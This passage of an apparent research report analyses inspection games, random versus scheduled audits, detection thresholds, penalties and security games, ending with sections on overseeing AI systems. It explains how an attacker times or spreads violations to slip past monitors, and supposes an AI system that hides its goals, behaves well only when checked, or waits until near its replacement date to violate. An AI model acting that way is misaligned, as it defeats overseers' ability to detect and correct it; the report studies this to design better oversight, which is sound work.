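Diamond's inspection game covers this case in continuous time. The monitor makes one inspection at some point in the year and another, which never fails, at the end. The attacker chooses when to start, and its gain is proportional to the time until detection. If it knows the inspection comes at midyear, it can get six months before detection by starting either on the first day or just after the inspection.

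The monitor can do better if the attacker can neither predict nor see the inspection. It draws the inspection date from the probability density 1/(1 − *t*), where *t* is time in years, between the start of the year and *t* = 1 − 1/*e*, or about 0.63. An attacker that starts later has less of the year left but is more likely to start after the inspection. With this density, the two effects cancel exactly, so the attacker expects to go undetected for 1/*e* of a year, or 4.4 months, whenever it starts in the first 0.63 of the year, and for less if it starts later. No other distribution does better for the monitor.

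A hidden random date has less advantage over a known date when inspections sometimes miss a violation. If the inspection during the year misses a violation with probability β, the expected delay is *e*^(−(1−β)) years with a hidden random date and 1/(2 − β) years with the best known date.

| Miss rate | Hidden random date | Known date |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 4.4 months | 6.0 months |
| 25% | 5.7 months | 6.9 months |
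| 50% | 7.3 months | 8.0 months |

If the attacker knows the inspection date, the best date also moves earlier as the miss rate rises, from midyear with no misses to the end of April at a miss rate of 50%. *Imperfect inspection games over time* (2002) adds false alarms to Diamond's model. False alarms do extra harm in this model because the attacker notices an inspection only if it produces one, and then knows that nothing else will happen until the end of the year.

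Randomizing the inspection date no longer helps when the attacker can see inspections. Suppose the monitor inspects at time *t* on average, measured in years. An attacker who starts at once expects a delay of *t*, and one who waits for the inspection before starting expects a delay of 1 − *t*. At least one of these delays is always half a year or more, and a fixed midyear inspection makes both exactly half a year.

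The same reasoning extends to *k* visible inspections, each with a miss rate of β. The best schedule is again fixed, and the expected delay is

1 / (1 + *k*(1 − β)) years.

Avenhaus and Krieger (2010), in *Unannounced Interim Inspections*, studied such problems for European nuclear plants, where the IAEA was replacing some scheduled visits with unannounced ones. They suggest choosing a target detection time and then finding the combinations of *k*, the number of inspections, and β, the chance that an inspection misses a violation, that meet it. For an expected delay of three months, for example, *k*(1 − β) has to equal 3. Three perfect inspections would meet that target, as would four that each miss 25% of violations or six that each miss half.

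Visible inspections therefore call for randomness in Dresher's game but not in this one, because the games differ in whether the evidence lasts. Now suppose there is no end date and the monitor inspects once a month on average. If the attacker knows the dates, it can start just after an inspection and have a month until the next. If inspections come at a constant random rate, regardless of when the last one was, it also has a month on average. But a known schedule lets the attacker stop and clean up the day before an inspection, while random inspections leave it no safe time to do so.

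Keeping a regular schedule secret works best against an attacker who can't see the visits. If the monitor inspects every month on a secret date, the expected delay is half a month. This advantage disappears as soon as the attacker notices one visit.

### When a schedule does better

Economists have studied the same choice for a regulator who wants a firm to keep up its standards. The firm wants to save effort, not steal. Varas, Marinovic and Skrzypacz (2020), in *Random Inspections and Periodic Reviews*, model a firm whose quality is either high or low and can change at any time. Effort makes high quality more likely. The firm profits from its reputation, which depends on the results of past inspections.

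They prove that the firm makes a full effort if and only if, at every moment,

E[ *e*^(−(*r*+λ)*T*) ] ≥ *q*.

Here *T* is the time until the next inspection, *r* is the rate at which the firm discounts future profits, and λ measures how quickly quality changes. *q* increases with the cost of effort. The firm gains less from working now when the inspection is further away, because quality may change again before then.

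With *r* + λ = 1 per year and *q* = 1/2, scheduled inspections can be at most 8.3 months apart. This limit is set by the firm's incentive just after an inspection, which is weakest then because the next one is furthest away. Later in the cycle the firm has more incentive than it needs. Random inspections at a constant rate keep the incentive the same at every moment, and an average of one a year is enough, about 30% fewer than with scheduled inspections.

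The regulator may also want the information for its own sake, for instance to direct students to good schools. A random inspection can then come too soon, when the last result is still reliable and there is little to learn. Varas and colleagues found that the best policy depends on which purpose matters more:

- If incentives are the main concern, inspections should come at a constant random rate.
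- If information is the main concern, they should follow a schedule.
- In between, the regulator should leave a firm alone for a fixed time after an inspection, then inspect some firms at once and the rest at a constant random rate.

In the example above, such a policy could leave every firm alone for 4.8 months, inspect 49% of them at that point, and then inspect each remaining firm at a rate of once a year. The average gap between inspections would be 10.9 months.

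These results assume that the regulator commits to its policy and uses reputation instead of fines. Varas and colleagues expect fines to favor scheduled inspections, because fines would make the incentive problem milder. Against an attacker, incentives are usually the only problem, so most of the cases in this report favor random inspections.

The best signals also arrive at random when the monitor can choose what kind of signal to collect. In *Dynamic Monitoring Design* (Wong, 2022), an employer designs its monitoring to keep a worker working. The best design produces rare but informative bad news at random times, and the employer dismisses the worker as soon as it arrives. Over time, the bad news should become rarer and more precise.

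Scheduled inspections can be best even when the only purpose of inspecting is to give incentives. *Should the Timing of Inspections be Predictable?* (Ball and Knoepfle, 2023) studies a worker on a long project that ends in either a breakthrough or a breakdown. The employer inspects at a cost and dismisses the worker if it finds shirking. Scheduled inspections are best if the work mainly brings a breakthrough closer, as when an entrepreneur develops a new product, while random inspections are best if the work mainly prevents a breakdown, as when someone operates dangerous machinery.

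Whether random or scheduled inspections work better depends on the worker's attitude to uncertainty about the date of punishment. Random inspections deter a worker who dislikes this uncertainty, but one who likes it would see them as a gamble worth taking. In the model, this attitude comes from how working or shirking changes how long the project is likely to last, not from the worker's personality. Guarding against sabotage or theft is more like preventing a breakdown than achieving a breakthrough, so this result also seems to favor random inspections there.

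Self-reporting can also make scheduled inspections the better choice. In *Relational enforcement* (2021), Wagner and Knoepfle consider an agent who is supposed to disclose its own violations. The inspector maximizes compliance by inspecting periodically and suspending inspections while the agent reports that it is out of compliance. Attackers won't make such reports, so the result applies better to firms with accidental leaks.

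### Choosing what to inspect

Randomizing which target to watch can help when an attacker is free to choose any of them. Suppose a monitor can watch only one of two databases, worth 1 and 2 to the attacker, and an attack on the watched one fails but carries no penalty. If the monitor always watches the more valuable database, the attacker takes the other and gains 1. If it watches the more valuable one two thirds of the time, the attacker gains 2/3 on average from attacking either. The monitor should watch valuable targets more often, but not so often that the attacker gains more by attacking the others.

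Random inspections work badly when there are too few of them. Suppose police have ten patrols for 100 roads, and a driver gains 1 by speeding undetected and loses 4 if caught. Drivers will slow down only if the chance of meeting a patrol is above 1/5. If the police place the ten patrols at random, the chance is 1/10 and nobody slows down. If they announce where the patrols are, drivers slow down on those ten roads. With 21 patrols, random placement would slow drivers on all 100 roads. For this reason, according to Varas and colleagues, Lazear found that enforcement should be predictable when monitoring is very costly and random otherwise.

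The police can do better still by announcing 49 roads and placing the ten patrols at random among them. The chance of meeting a patrol is then just over 1/5 on each road, so drivers slow down on 49 roads instead of ten. This is a crackdown. In *A Theory of Optimal Random Crackdowns*, Eeckhout, Persico and Todd (2010) show that concentrating police in occasional periods of intense surveillance can be the best policy for a range of police objectives, and they find support for this in Belgian traffic data.

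Crackdowns work in this example because drivers have to use particular roads. An attacker who can choose its target would avoid the 49 roads. Announced crackdowns therefore suit a large population in which each person has one opportunity, but they are a poor defense against a single attacker who has many opportunities.

### Moving the alarm threshold

The section on accounting periods showed that the best test against a thief who needs a fixed total isn't random. A moving threshold can still help in other cases, and it doesn't have to be secret if the possible damage varies over time.

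Ghafouri, Abbas and colleagues (2016), in *Optimal Thresholds for Anomaly-Based Intrusion Detection in Dynamical Environments*, use the example of a city's water supply, where an attack does more damage when demand is high. The attacker knows the thresholds and starts at the hour that will do the most damage. With the best fixed threshold, detection takes six hours. The attack starts at hour 9 and does 99 units of damage, and false alarms bring the operator's total loss to 182.

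The operator can instead make the detector insensitive during the first eleven hours, when demand is low, very sensitive from hour 12 to hour 15, and slightly less sensitive afterwards. The worst attack then does only 39 units of damage, and the total loss falls to 139, including a penalty of 10 for each change of threshold. The benefit shrinks as this penalty rises, and at 45 or more per change the operator does best to keep the threshold fixed.

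A random threshold instead helps because the attacker has to decide how far to go without knowing where the threshold is, as in the plutonium study by Siri and colleagues. *A Bayesian Nash equilibrium-based moving target defense against stealthy sensor attacks* (Umsonst, Sarıtaş and colleagues, 2021) models an attacker who falsifies the sensor readings of an industrial plant. The operator draws a new threshold at the start of each period. The attacker knows the probability of each threshold but not which one was drawn, finishes the attack before the next draw, and gains nothing if the operator detects it.

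They worked out exactly when the operator should randomize. Let *c* be the cost of a false alarm. Let τ₁ < … < τₘ be the mean times between false alarms for the available thresholds, and *I*ₘ the damage that a hidden attack can do at the highest one. An equilibrium with a random threshold exists if and only if

*c*/τₘ₋₁ − *c*/τₘ ≤ *I*ₘ.

The left side is what the operator saves on false alarms by using the highest threshold instead of the next one down. If this saving is greater than any damage the attacker could do, the operator should always use the highest threshold. Otherwise no fixed threshold is stable, because an attacker who knew the threshold would stay just below it, and the operator would then want to lower it.

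The numerical example is a system of four water tanks. The operator can choose among six thresholds but never uses the lowest. The last column gives the damage implied by the published probabilities, in the same units as the cost of false alarms.

| Mean time between false alarms | Probability of use | Damage of the largest hidden attack |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 33% | 534 |
| 1,000 | 17% | 801 |
| 10,000 | 10% | 1,067 |
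| 100,000 | 7% | 1,334 |
| 1,000,000 | 33% | 1,601 |

An attack that does 534 units of damage always stays hidden. One that does 1,601 stays hidden only when the operator has drawn the highest threshold, which happens a third of the time, so it is also worth 534 on average. The attacks in between have the same average. The operator limits the attacker to what the lowest threshold in the table would allow, while using that threshold only a third of the time. The operator loses about 152 to false alarms, compared with 432 if it always used that threshold.

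The operator's combined loss from false alarms and damage is about 685 with the random threshold, compared with 844 with the best fixed threshold against an attacker who knows it. This reduction of about a fifth is worthwhile but modest.

The results depend heavily on the assumption that a detected attacker gains nothing, which Umsonst and colleagues call strong and mostly favorable to the defender. The assumption fits an attack that is useless unless completed. An attacker who keeps whatever it took before the alarm, like the one facing CUSUM, risks less by going too far.

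An attack is more likely to be detected if it lasts for several draws of the threshold. The largest attack in the table stays hidden for one period with probability 1/3, but for three periods with probability 1/27. A random threshold therefore gives attackers an incentive to finish quickly.

### Random looks at a slow attacker

Random inspections similarly discourage attackers from spreading violations over many periods, since each period with a violation gives the monitor another chance to find one. This works only if the attacker doesn't know the inspection dates. Burnat and Davidson (2026), in *A Benchmark for Strategic Auditee Gaming Under Continuous Compliance Monitoring*, simulate a company that must report a fairness score for its AI system in each of twelve rounds. Under one of their policies, a random number generator picks four rounds in advance for an auditor to check, and the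 company knows which ones.

The company reports honestly in those four rounds and exaggerates its score by 0.05 in the other eight, so the auditor never notices. Auditing every round after the first suspicious one also fails, because the company makes sure no scheduled audit finds anything suspicious. A schedule that looks random protects no better than a regular one if the company knows it in advance.

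If the auditor draws the four rounds privately, any round could be audited. The chance of auditing at least one exaggerated round is then as follows.

| Rounds with an exaggerated score | Chance that the auditor checks at least one |
|---|---|
| 1 | 33% |
| 2 | 58% |
| 4 | 86% |
| 8 | 99.8% |

The auditor also has to recognize the exaggeration when it inspects a report. Its tolerance depends on how many cases the company's report covers. For a reported score of 0.5, it accepts a discrepancy of up to 0.031 if the report covers 1,000 cases and up to 0.098 if it covers 100. The auditor would therefore catch an exaggeration of 0.05 with 1,000 cases but miss it with 100, however often it inspects. Requiring at least 500 cases would lower the tolerance to 0.044, which is small enough to catch the exaggeration.

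The same problem arises whenever smaller violations are harder to recognize. In this example, an attacker needs to do 6 units of harm in total, and the monitor inspects each period with probability 1/5. The second column assumes that an inspection always catches a violation, whatever its size. The third assumes that an inspection measures harm with normally distributed noise (standard deviation 1) and raises an alarm if the measurement exceeds 2.

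| How the attacker divides 6 units | Caught if every look succeeds | Caught if looks are noisy |
|---|---|---|
| 6 in one period | 20% | 20% |
| 3 in each of two periods | 36% | 31% |
| 2 in each of three periods | 49% | 27% |
| 1 in each of six periods | 74% | 18% |
| 0.5 in each of twelve periods | 93% | 15% |

The attacker should do all the harm at once if inspections are perfect, but spread it over all twelve periods if they are noisy. Roughly, spreading helps the attacker if halving the size of a violation more than halves the chance that an inspection detects it.

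The monitor can avoid this weakness by inspecting the running total instead of the latest period, as a stocktake does. If each random inspection in the example measured the running total with the same noise and threshold, the chance of catching the attacker who takes 0.5 per period would rise from 15% to 84%. The attacker's best reply would then be to wait and take all 6 units in the last period, when it again faces only a 20% chance of an inspection. A monitor that inspects the running total at random therefore also needs a guaranteed inspection at the end.

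## When penalties deter an attacker who can adjust

Inspections deter only if the attacker has something to lose. The usual rule is that a violation isn't worthwhile if the probability of getting caught, multiplied by the penalty, exceeds the gain. In the two-by-two game, the attacker gains 1 if undetected and ends up 5 worse off than that if caught, so the rule again requires a detection probability of 1/5.

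### The deterrence condition with a variable pace

An attacker who chooses its pace changes both the detection probability and the gain. Let G(*m*) be the gain from a plan *m* and D(*m*) the probability that the monitor detects it. A penalty *P* deters the attacker only if

D(*m*) × *P* > G(*m*) for every plan *m*.

The penalty therefore has to exceed the highest ratio of gain to detection probability among the attacker's plans. A penalty set for one kind of attack may not deter another.

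Under CUSUM, for example, an attacker who continues until the alarm sounds is certain to be detected, so the penalty has to exceed the attacker's total gain. Suppose this gain equals the damage, the mean time between false alarms is 10,000 periods, and investigations clear all honest people. A penalty of 20 deters an attack at a pace of 1, which gains about 15, but not one at a pace of 0.033, which gains 77. If false alarms become a hundred times rarer, the penalty needed to deter the most profitable slow attack rises to 768.

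Even these penalties don't deter an attacker who can stop early. Taking 1 unit in a single period when the score is zero raises the probability of an alarm by only about 3 in 10,000. A penalty would have to exceed 3,000 units to make that theft unprofitable, and the attacker can repeat it once the score has fallen again.

The condition is easier to satisfy when the attacker needs a fixed total. Avenhaus and Okada (1992), in *Statistical Criteria for Sequential Inspector-Leadership Games*, study a monitor that announces its test before the first period. The attacker then decides whether to violate and how to divide its total over the periods. It loses *b* if the monitor catches it, gains *d* if the monitor misses it, and loses *f* if it complies but suffers a false alarm. With a false-alarm probability of α over all periods, complying is worth −*f*α on average. Violating is worth −*b* times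 the detection probability plus *d* times the miss rate. Complying is at least as good when

detection probability ≥ (*d* + *f*α) / (*b* + *d*).

Here, the detection probability is the chance of catching an attacker that divides its total as well as it can. False alarms make deterrence harder because they make compliance less attractive.

With *d* = 1, *b* = 4 and *f* = 0, the monitor needs a detection probability of 1/5 to deter the attacker. In the earlier example of 6 units spread over twelve periods, the sum test reaches this with a 0.5% chance of a false alarm over the whole run, compared with 5.6% for separate thresholds in each period. The sum test therefore deters the same attacker with about a tenth of the false alarms.

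Avenhaus and Okada also consider monitoring without an end date, where both sides care less about events further in the future. Under their assumptions, the monitor can judge a test by its mean time to a false alarm and its mean detection delay, the same two averages used to judge CUSUM.

### Why small violations need smaller penalties

If small and large violations carry the same penalty, the attacker has less reason to keep violations small. Economists use the term "marginal deterrence" for the incentive to choose the lesser violation.

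Suppose the monitor catches any violation with probability 1/5 and the largest penalty is 20. A small violation gains the attacker 2 and a large one gains 5. If both carry the maximum penalty, the small one is worth 2 − 4 = −2 and the large one 5 − 4 = 1, so the attacker chooses the large one. If the penalty for the small violation falls to 4, that violation is worth 2 − 0.8 = 1.2, and the attacker switches to it. The lighter penalty for the small violation reduces the harm here because even the maximum can't deter the large one. If the maximum could deter the large one, the monitor would do better to deter both.

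A monitor that detects large violations more easily already gives the attacker some reason to keep violations small, but only up to a point. In the next table, the attacker commits a single act against an alarm threshold of 2, with noise of standard deviation 1, and gains and keeps an amount equal to the act's size.

| Size of the act | Chance of an alarm | Net gain with a flat penalty of 4 | Net gain with a penalty of 2 per unit |
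|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16% | 0.4 | 0.7 |
| 2 | 50% | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 84% | −0.4 | −2.0 |
| 6 | over 99.9% | 2.0 | −6.0 |

With the flat penalty, an act of size 3 is unprofitable but an act of size 6 is profitable, because once detection is nearly certain, taking more adds to the gain without adding to the expected penalty. The proportional penalty removes the incentive for very large acts but leaves small ones profitable. Deterring acts of every size would take a proportional penalty of about 44 per unit, because the smallest acts barely raise the chance of an alarm.

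*Optimally Auditing Adversarial Agents* (Das, Yu and Zhang, 2026) mentions two actual penalty scales that differ in this respect. China fines unlicensed exporters five to ten times their illicit turnover, while Virginia charges drivers who evade a toll the unpaid amount plus a fee of up to $100. If an exporter's gain equals its turnover, a detection probability of 10% to 20% deters exports of any size. With the full $100 fee, a detection probability of about 5% deters a driver from evading a $5 toll, but it takes 33% to deter one from evading $50 at once.

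The same problem can arise over time. If the first small theft already carries the maximum penalty, an attacker who has committed it has no reason to stop. Von Stengel's model avoids this by making the penalty proportional to the theft in progress.

### Keeping a promise to inspect

Maschler's result that the monitor should announce its strategy also holds for imperfect tests. According to *Decision procedures for safeguards systems* (1990), the inspected party complies with certainty if the inspector announces a suitable procedure.

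As in the two-by-two game, the monitor is then tempted to stop inspecting. A verifiable random device can prove that the monitor drew the inspection dates fairly, but not that anyone carried out the inspections. Paying an outside auditor for a fixed number of inspections, regardless of the results, would make the monitor's promise to inspect more credible. So would publishing proof that each inspection took place, as long as the proof doesn't help the attacker time its next violation.

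The monitor may also keep inspecting to learn whether the risk is high. *Data-Driven Monitoring and Deterrence in a Changing Environment* (Che, Kim and Mierendorff, 2026) models a risk that switches between high and low without the monitor seeing it, as when someone discovers a tax loophole and the government later closes it. Opportunities to violate arise only when the risk is high, and each goes to a different person. That person violates if the chance of detection is below the gain divided by the penalty. The monitor cannot commit to a policy, and it learns that the risk is high only by catching someone.

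Che and colleagues compare three monitors. A static monitor ignores its past findings. A myopic one uses them to estimate the current risk and monitors only when the expected harm justifies the cost. A forward-looking one also considers what it will learn. In their numerical example, the risk is high half the time and people violate unless the chance of detection is at least 30%. Solving their equations for this case gives the following results.

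| Monitor | Share of opportunities people use to violate | Monitor's expected loss |
|---|---|---|
| Static | 75% | 0.75 |
| Myopic | about 82% | 0.75 |
| Forward-looking | about 67% | about 0.66 |

The myopic monitor gains nothing from its data because it cuts back its monitoring as soon as the risk seems low enough, and so never collects the evidence that would make stopping worthwhile. But when Che and colleagues hold the violation rate fixed and add reports of violations from other sources, such as victims or whistleblowers, the myopic monitor can do better than the static one.

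The forward-looking monitor inspects more than the immediate harm justifies, and people violate less often because they expect this. The extra inspections partly replace a formal commitment, but most people with an opportunity still violate. A monitor that could commit to an inspection rate slightly above 30% would deter them all.

The advantage disappears if people can see the same detection records as the monitor. They then adjust to its current estimate of the risk, and all three monitors have the same expected loss. A monitor should therefore be more willing to publish its policy than its findings. The model also assumes that nobody expects a second opportunity, so these results don't cover a persistent attacker who stays quiet to make the risk look low.

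Che and colleagues conclude that heavier penalties reduce violations only if the monitor is forward-looking. This is right when the comparison is with the static monitor, since the violation rate then stays at 75% whatever the penalty. But their equilibrium condition seems to imply that heavier penalties also reduce violations modestly with the myopic monitor. In the example, an ever heavier penalty would lower the violation rate from 82% towards 75% with the myopic monitor and from 67% towards about 62% with the forward-looking one. The monitor's willingness to keep looking seems to matter more here than the size of the penalty.

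With many targets, a monitor can apply the same idea by giving each target a priority equal to the highest cost at which it would still be worth watching. A target's priority usually falls while the monitor watches it and finds nothing, and can rise while nobody is watching. The monitor therefore returns to targets that once looked safe. Che and colleagues present this rule as a practical approximation because it isn't always optimal.

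### A firm that redesigns its violation

In the models discussed so far, detection ends the violation. *Adaptive Enforcement with AI-Augmented Monitoring* (Jin, Sokol and Wagman, 2026) studies a firm that can continue in another form. A regulator first commits to a detection technology, and the firm then chooses whether to engage in harmful conduct. If the regulator detects and sanctions the conduct, the firm can pay to redesign the violation, and the regulator has to detect the new version from scratch.

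When sanctions are bounded, the model has three equilibria in which both sides respond only to the current situation:

- **Full compliance:** the firm never starts.
- **Harm until recognition:** the firm violates until the regulator catches it, then stops.
- **Persistent redesign:** the firm replaces each version that the regulator catches with a new one.

A simplified example shows why the limit on sanctions matters. Suppose the violation earns the firm 1 a month, each detection brings a sanction of 6, and each redesign costs 3 and takes no time. Starting the violation pays if detection takes more than six months. Redesigning after a detection pays if the next detection takes more than nine months, because the firm must recover both the redesign cost and the next sanction.

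| Months until detection | Firm's profit on the first version | Profit on each redesign | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 6 | 3 | Persistent redesign, one case every 12 months |
| 10 | 4 | 1 | Persistent redesign, one case every 10 months |
| 8 | 2 | −1 | Harm until recognition, one case in all |
| 5 | −1 | −4 | Compliance, no cases |

If the regulator could raise the sanction to 13, the firm would comply even when detection took a year. With the sanction limited to 6, the regulator has to detect violations faster. Cutting detection time from twelve months to ten produces 20% more cases but doesn't reduce the harm, because the firm always has a version in operation. Cutting it to eight months ends the harm after the first case.

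Jin and colleagues find the same kind of threshold for investment in AI monitoring. Below it, more intense monitoring may increase the regulator's workload without reducing total harm, because the firm keeps redesigning the violation and the regulator keeps detecting new versions. Above it, the firm stops once the regulator has recognized the violation. A rising number of detected violations can therefore mean that the regulator has spent too little, so it is poor evidence that monitoring works.

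The firm can use AI too. If AI cuts the redesign cost in the example from 3 to 1, redesigning is profitable whenever detection takes more than seven months. A regulator that needs eight months for detection would have stopped the firm at the old cost, but at the new cost the firm would keep redesigning. Jin and colleagues likewise find that cheaper redesign raises the level of monitoring needed for deterrence.

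Human review capacity can limit how many violations are found. Suppose 50 of 10,000 filings contain violations and staff can review 100 filings a month. An AI monitor with a detection probability of 80% and a false-alarm rate of 1% flags 40 violations and about 100 innocent filings. Reviewers who pick flagged cases at random would then find about 29 of the violations. A more sensitive monitor, with a detection probability of 95% and a false-alarm rate of 2%, flags so many innocent filings that reviewers would find only about 19. Halving the first monitor's false-alarm rate would let them find all 40 violations it flags. Jin and colleagues conclude that the false-alarm rate matters as much as detection intensity when review capacity is short.

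*Adaptive Antitrust Agency Enforcement and the Use of AI* makes a similar argument for competition law, where firms use algorithms to change how harmful conduct looks without changing its effect. The article distinguishes detecting conduct from recognizing a new pattern as a violation, and argues that enforcement depends on how quickly agencies learn such patterns. It predicts the same for phishing, robocalls and investment scams.

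Both works identify a threshold in theory but don't show how much an actual regulator would need to invest. In the simplified example, the amount depends on the firm's monthly profit, its redesign cost and the speed of detection, and a regulator may know none of these well.

### Optimal audits when the worst outcome prevails

Redesign hides a violation from the monitor. People who make false claims for benefits or credit can instead avoid detection when there are many of them, because the monitor can audit only a limited number of claims. Das and colleagues model many people who each report a type, such as a level of assets, and receive a payment that depends on the report. The monitor announces the probability of auditing each type of report. An audit always detects a false report, which is then penalized.

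A single policy may have several equilibria, and Das and colleagues assume that people settle on the one that is worst for the monitor. This assumption is weaker than collusion in the usual sense, because nobody acts against their own interest and group members don't share their gains.

In an example from Das and colleagues, half the people are entitled to a payment of 1 and half to 2, and falsely claiming the higher payment carries a penalty of 4. If the audit probability is *p*, someone entitled to 1 expects 2 − 4*p* from a false claim and 1 from an honest one, so the two are equal at *p* = 1/4. At exactly 1/4, these people may all lie, which leaves the monitor with a payoff of only 0.25. Slightly above 1/4, everyone is honest and the monitor's payoff is close to 1.875. No single audit probability is best, because the monitor always gains by moving a little closer to 1/4 from above. Das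 and colleagues therefore give an algorithm that comes as close to the best payoff as the monitor wants.

Das and colleagues prove that a monitor gains nothing by looking at the reports before deciding how much to audit, if each audit has a fixed cost and penalties rise no faster, in proportion, than payments. Both the Chinese and the Virginian scales meet the condition on penalties. Fixed audit probabilities can already rule out the bad equilibria, so an adaptive policy can't do better. The result doesn't cover penalties that rise more steeply than payments, which a monitor might choose for marginal deterrence.

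A fixed audit budget makes the worst equilibrium harder to avoid. Suppose 1,000 people apply in the example above and the monitor can afford 200 audits. If everyone is honest, 500 people claim the higher payment, so the monitor can audit 40% of those claims and lying is unprofitable. But if everyone claims the higher payment, the monitor can audit only 20%. A false claim is then worth 2 − 0.8 = 1.2, and lying is profitable. Both outcomes are stable, so the monitor has to plan for the one in which everyone claims the higher payment.

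Das and colleagues prove that the budget must exceed the number of people times the extra payment for claiming the highest type instead of the next one down, divided by the penalty. Here that is 1,000 × 1/4 = 250 audits. Once people are honest, slightly more than 125 audits are enough to keep them honest, but the monitor needs the rest in reserve in case everyone starts to lie. Avenhaus and Kilgour (2004), in *Efficient distributions of arms-control inspection effort*, study the related problem of how much effort nuclear inspectors need to deter every violation when they inspect several independent parties.

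In this model, a heavier penalty can only help the monitor, because it can double the penalty and halve the audit probability, which lowers the cost without changing anyone's incentives. In the accounting game, by contrast, undetected theft at first rose as the penalty increased, because the monitor couldn't commit to its thresholds.

The monitor doesn't need to know in advance how many people are entitled to each payment. If it plays the game repeatedly, Das and colleagues' learning algorithm brings its average payoff close to that of the best fixed policy, even if these numbers change from round to round. But the people in this model respond to each announced policy separately and don't try to mislead the algorithm over time.

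### Security games for AI oversight

Researchers have proposed similar methods for overseeing AI. A Stackelberg security game is a game in which a defender commits to a random allocation of limited resources and an attacker observes the probabilities before choosing a target. The earlier example of the two databases was a small one. Kim, Choo and colleagues (2026), in *Incentive-Aware AI Safety via Strategic Resource Allocation*, point out that the US Federal Air Marshals Service, the US Coast Guard and Los Angeles International Airport have used such games to plan patrols. They propose three uses in AI oversight:

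- **Training data:** auditors decide which human feedback to recheck, knowing that some contributors may corrupt it deliberately.
- **Evaluation:** an organization divides its reviewers among fields such as coding, medicine and law according to how much harm a failure would do in each.
- **Deployment:** a company assigns AI models of different cost and reliability to tasks, expecting attacks or failures where its protection is weakest.

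Kim and colleagues assume the attacker knows the audit probabilities. They consider this assumption cautious because attackers can often learn part of an auditing policy, such as which contributors get rechecked. A policy that works against a fully informed attacker should also work against one who knows less.

The proposal contains no experiments. Experience with airports is only limited evidence for it, because an airport has a known list of places to protect, while a general-purpose AI model can perform an open-ended range of tasks and some failures appear only when several models interact. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that the payoffs are hard to estimate and may change quickly. Without payoffs, a monitor can compare audit schedules but can't work out how heavy a penalty must be to deter an attacker. The benchmark by Burnat and Davidson has the same limit, since it simulates responses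 to announced audit rules without specifying what either side gains or loses.

Kim and colleagues apply the games to people and institutions and do not treat the AI model as a player with interests. Whether penalties could also deter the model is a separate question.

### What could serve as a penalty for an AI system

The obvious penalties are shutting a system down, retraining it and taking away its access to tools or data. All three can reduce harm even if the system has no preference about them. Singh's monitor, for example, limits harm by stopping the system permanently, and its guarantee doesn't depend on the system's preferences. This is prevention, which works after detection, whereas deterrence works beforehand and requires the system to anticipate the penalty, prefer to avoid it and choose its actions accordingly.

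How much each measure deters would depend on the system's goals:

- **Shutdown** would matter to a system that needs to keep running to achieve something. It wouldn't matter to one that cares only about finishing the current task, or one that expects another copy to pursue the same goal.
- **Retraining** would matter to a system that wants to keep its present goals. But such a system would also have more reason to hide them, and might behave well only while it expects someone to check.
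- **Loss of access** would matter in proportion to what the system still expects to do with that access.

The last point creates a problem near the end of a deployment. Suppose a system values its access at 0.1 per period, can gain 1 from a violation and faces a detection probability of 1/2. With *n* periods left, the expected loss from shutdown is 0.05*n*, which deters the violation only while more than 20 periods remain. A system that knows its replacement date would have reason to wait until close to that date. Shutting a system down for any violation also removes marginal deterrence, because a system that has committed a small violation loses nothing further by committing a large one.

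A training process can lower a system's reward whenever a monitor detects a violation, which makes similar behavior less likely later, even if the system doesn't understand the penalty or want to avoid it. The deterrence condition still describes what training encourages. If a violation earns extra reward and the monitor rarely detects it, the expected reward remains higher for violating than for complying, and training may favor violations that the monitor misses.

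A developer or a human user is a more familiar target for penalties. Both can lose money, contracts or legal rights, and a court can identify who should pay. A fine on the developer changes its incentive to monitor, but doesn't directly change what the AI system gains or loses. In the two-by-two game, a fine that doubles the monitor's loss from a missed violation cuts the equilibrium violation rate from 10% to 5%. This result assumes that the AI system responds to penalties imposed on it. If it doesn't, the fine can help only by making the developer prevent or repair more of the harm.

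Liability can also fall on the company that uses the system. De Chiara, Manna and Singh (2026), in *Mitigating Generative AI Hallucinations*, ask whether developers or operators should pay for harm from an AI system's false statements. In their model, making operators liable can be desirable only if it leads them to monitor the system, and the best arrangement may change as the technology develops. Their model concerns errors, but the monitoring condition seems equally relevant to deliberate violations, since fining an operator who cannot check the system would not make the system safer.

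## Laboratory games and field trials with people

Experiments with people can test whether the monitor and the attacker each work out the other's best reply and act on it, as the models assume. In a laboratory, researchers set the payoffs themselves, so they can compare what people do with an exact prediction. In the field, they can randomly assign different kinds of monitoring and measure how much each one reduces violations. In both settings, the attacker usually has fewer options than in the models, and in some experiments it can decide only whether to violate.

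### Heavier penalties in the laboratory

In the two-by-two game, a heavier penalty doesn't reduce violations, because the monitor responds by inspecting less. *Punishment Deters Crime Because Humans Are Bounded in Their Strategic Decision-Making* (Rauhut and Junker, 2009) tested this prediction with 196 people at the University of Leipzig. Half played potential thieves and half played monitors, and they kept these roles for 30 rounds. Each round put them in new groups of two thieves and two monitors. Each thief could steal from the other, in which case the thief gained 5 points and the victim lost 10. Each monitor watched one thief and could spend 5 points to inspect. An inspection always revealed a theft if there was one, and the monitor then earned 10 points. The penalty for a caught thief was 6 points in half of the rounds and 25 in the other half.

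With these payoffs, the equilibrium theft rate is the cost of an inspection divided by the reward, or 50%, whatever the penalty. The equilibrium inspection rate is the gain from theft divided by the penalty, or 83% for the low penalty and 20% for the high one. Some sessions started with the low penalty and the others with the high one. The observed figures below are ranges containing the middle half of the rounds.

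| Penalty | Thefts predicted | Thefts observed | Inspections predicted | Inspections observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6, played first | 50% | 54–66% | 83% | 48–56% |
| 25, played second | 50% | 33–46% | 20% | 31–40% |
| 25, played first | 50% | 44–52% | 20% | 42–56% |
| 6, played second | 50% | 64–72% | 83% | 54–64% |

Monitors inspected less when the penalty was high, but the change was much smaller than predicted. Theft also fell, which the theory doesn't predict.

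Both sides moved in the profitable direction, but by far too little to maximize their earnings. In the sessions that started with the low penalty, monitors inspected about 52% of the time, so a theft earned 5 − 0.52 × 6, or about 1.9 points on average. Someone who cared only about money would always have stolen. After the penalty rose, a theft lost about 4 points on average, so the most profitable theft rate was zero, but the actual rate only fell from about 60% to about 40%. Monitors had little reason to be precise, since at these theft rates an inspection gained or lost them only about 1 point on average.

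In equilibrium, the heavier penalty would raise the share of opportunities that end in an uninspected theft from 8% to 40%. With this partial adjustment, the share was probably slightly lower under the heavier penalty. Judging by the midpoints of the observed ranges, it was about 25% with the heavier penalty and 29% with the lighter one in the first set of sessions, and about 24% and 28% in the second. At least over 15 rounds, the monitors didn't relax enough to cancel the benefit of the heavier penalty.

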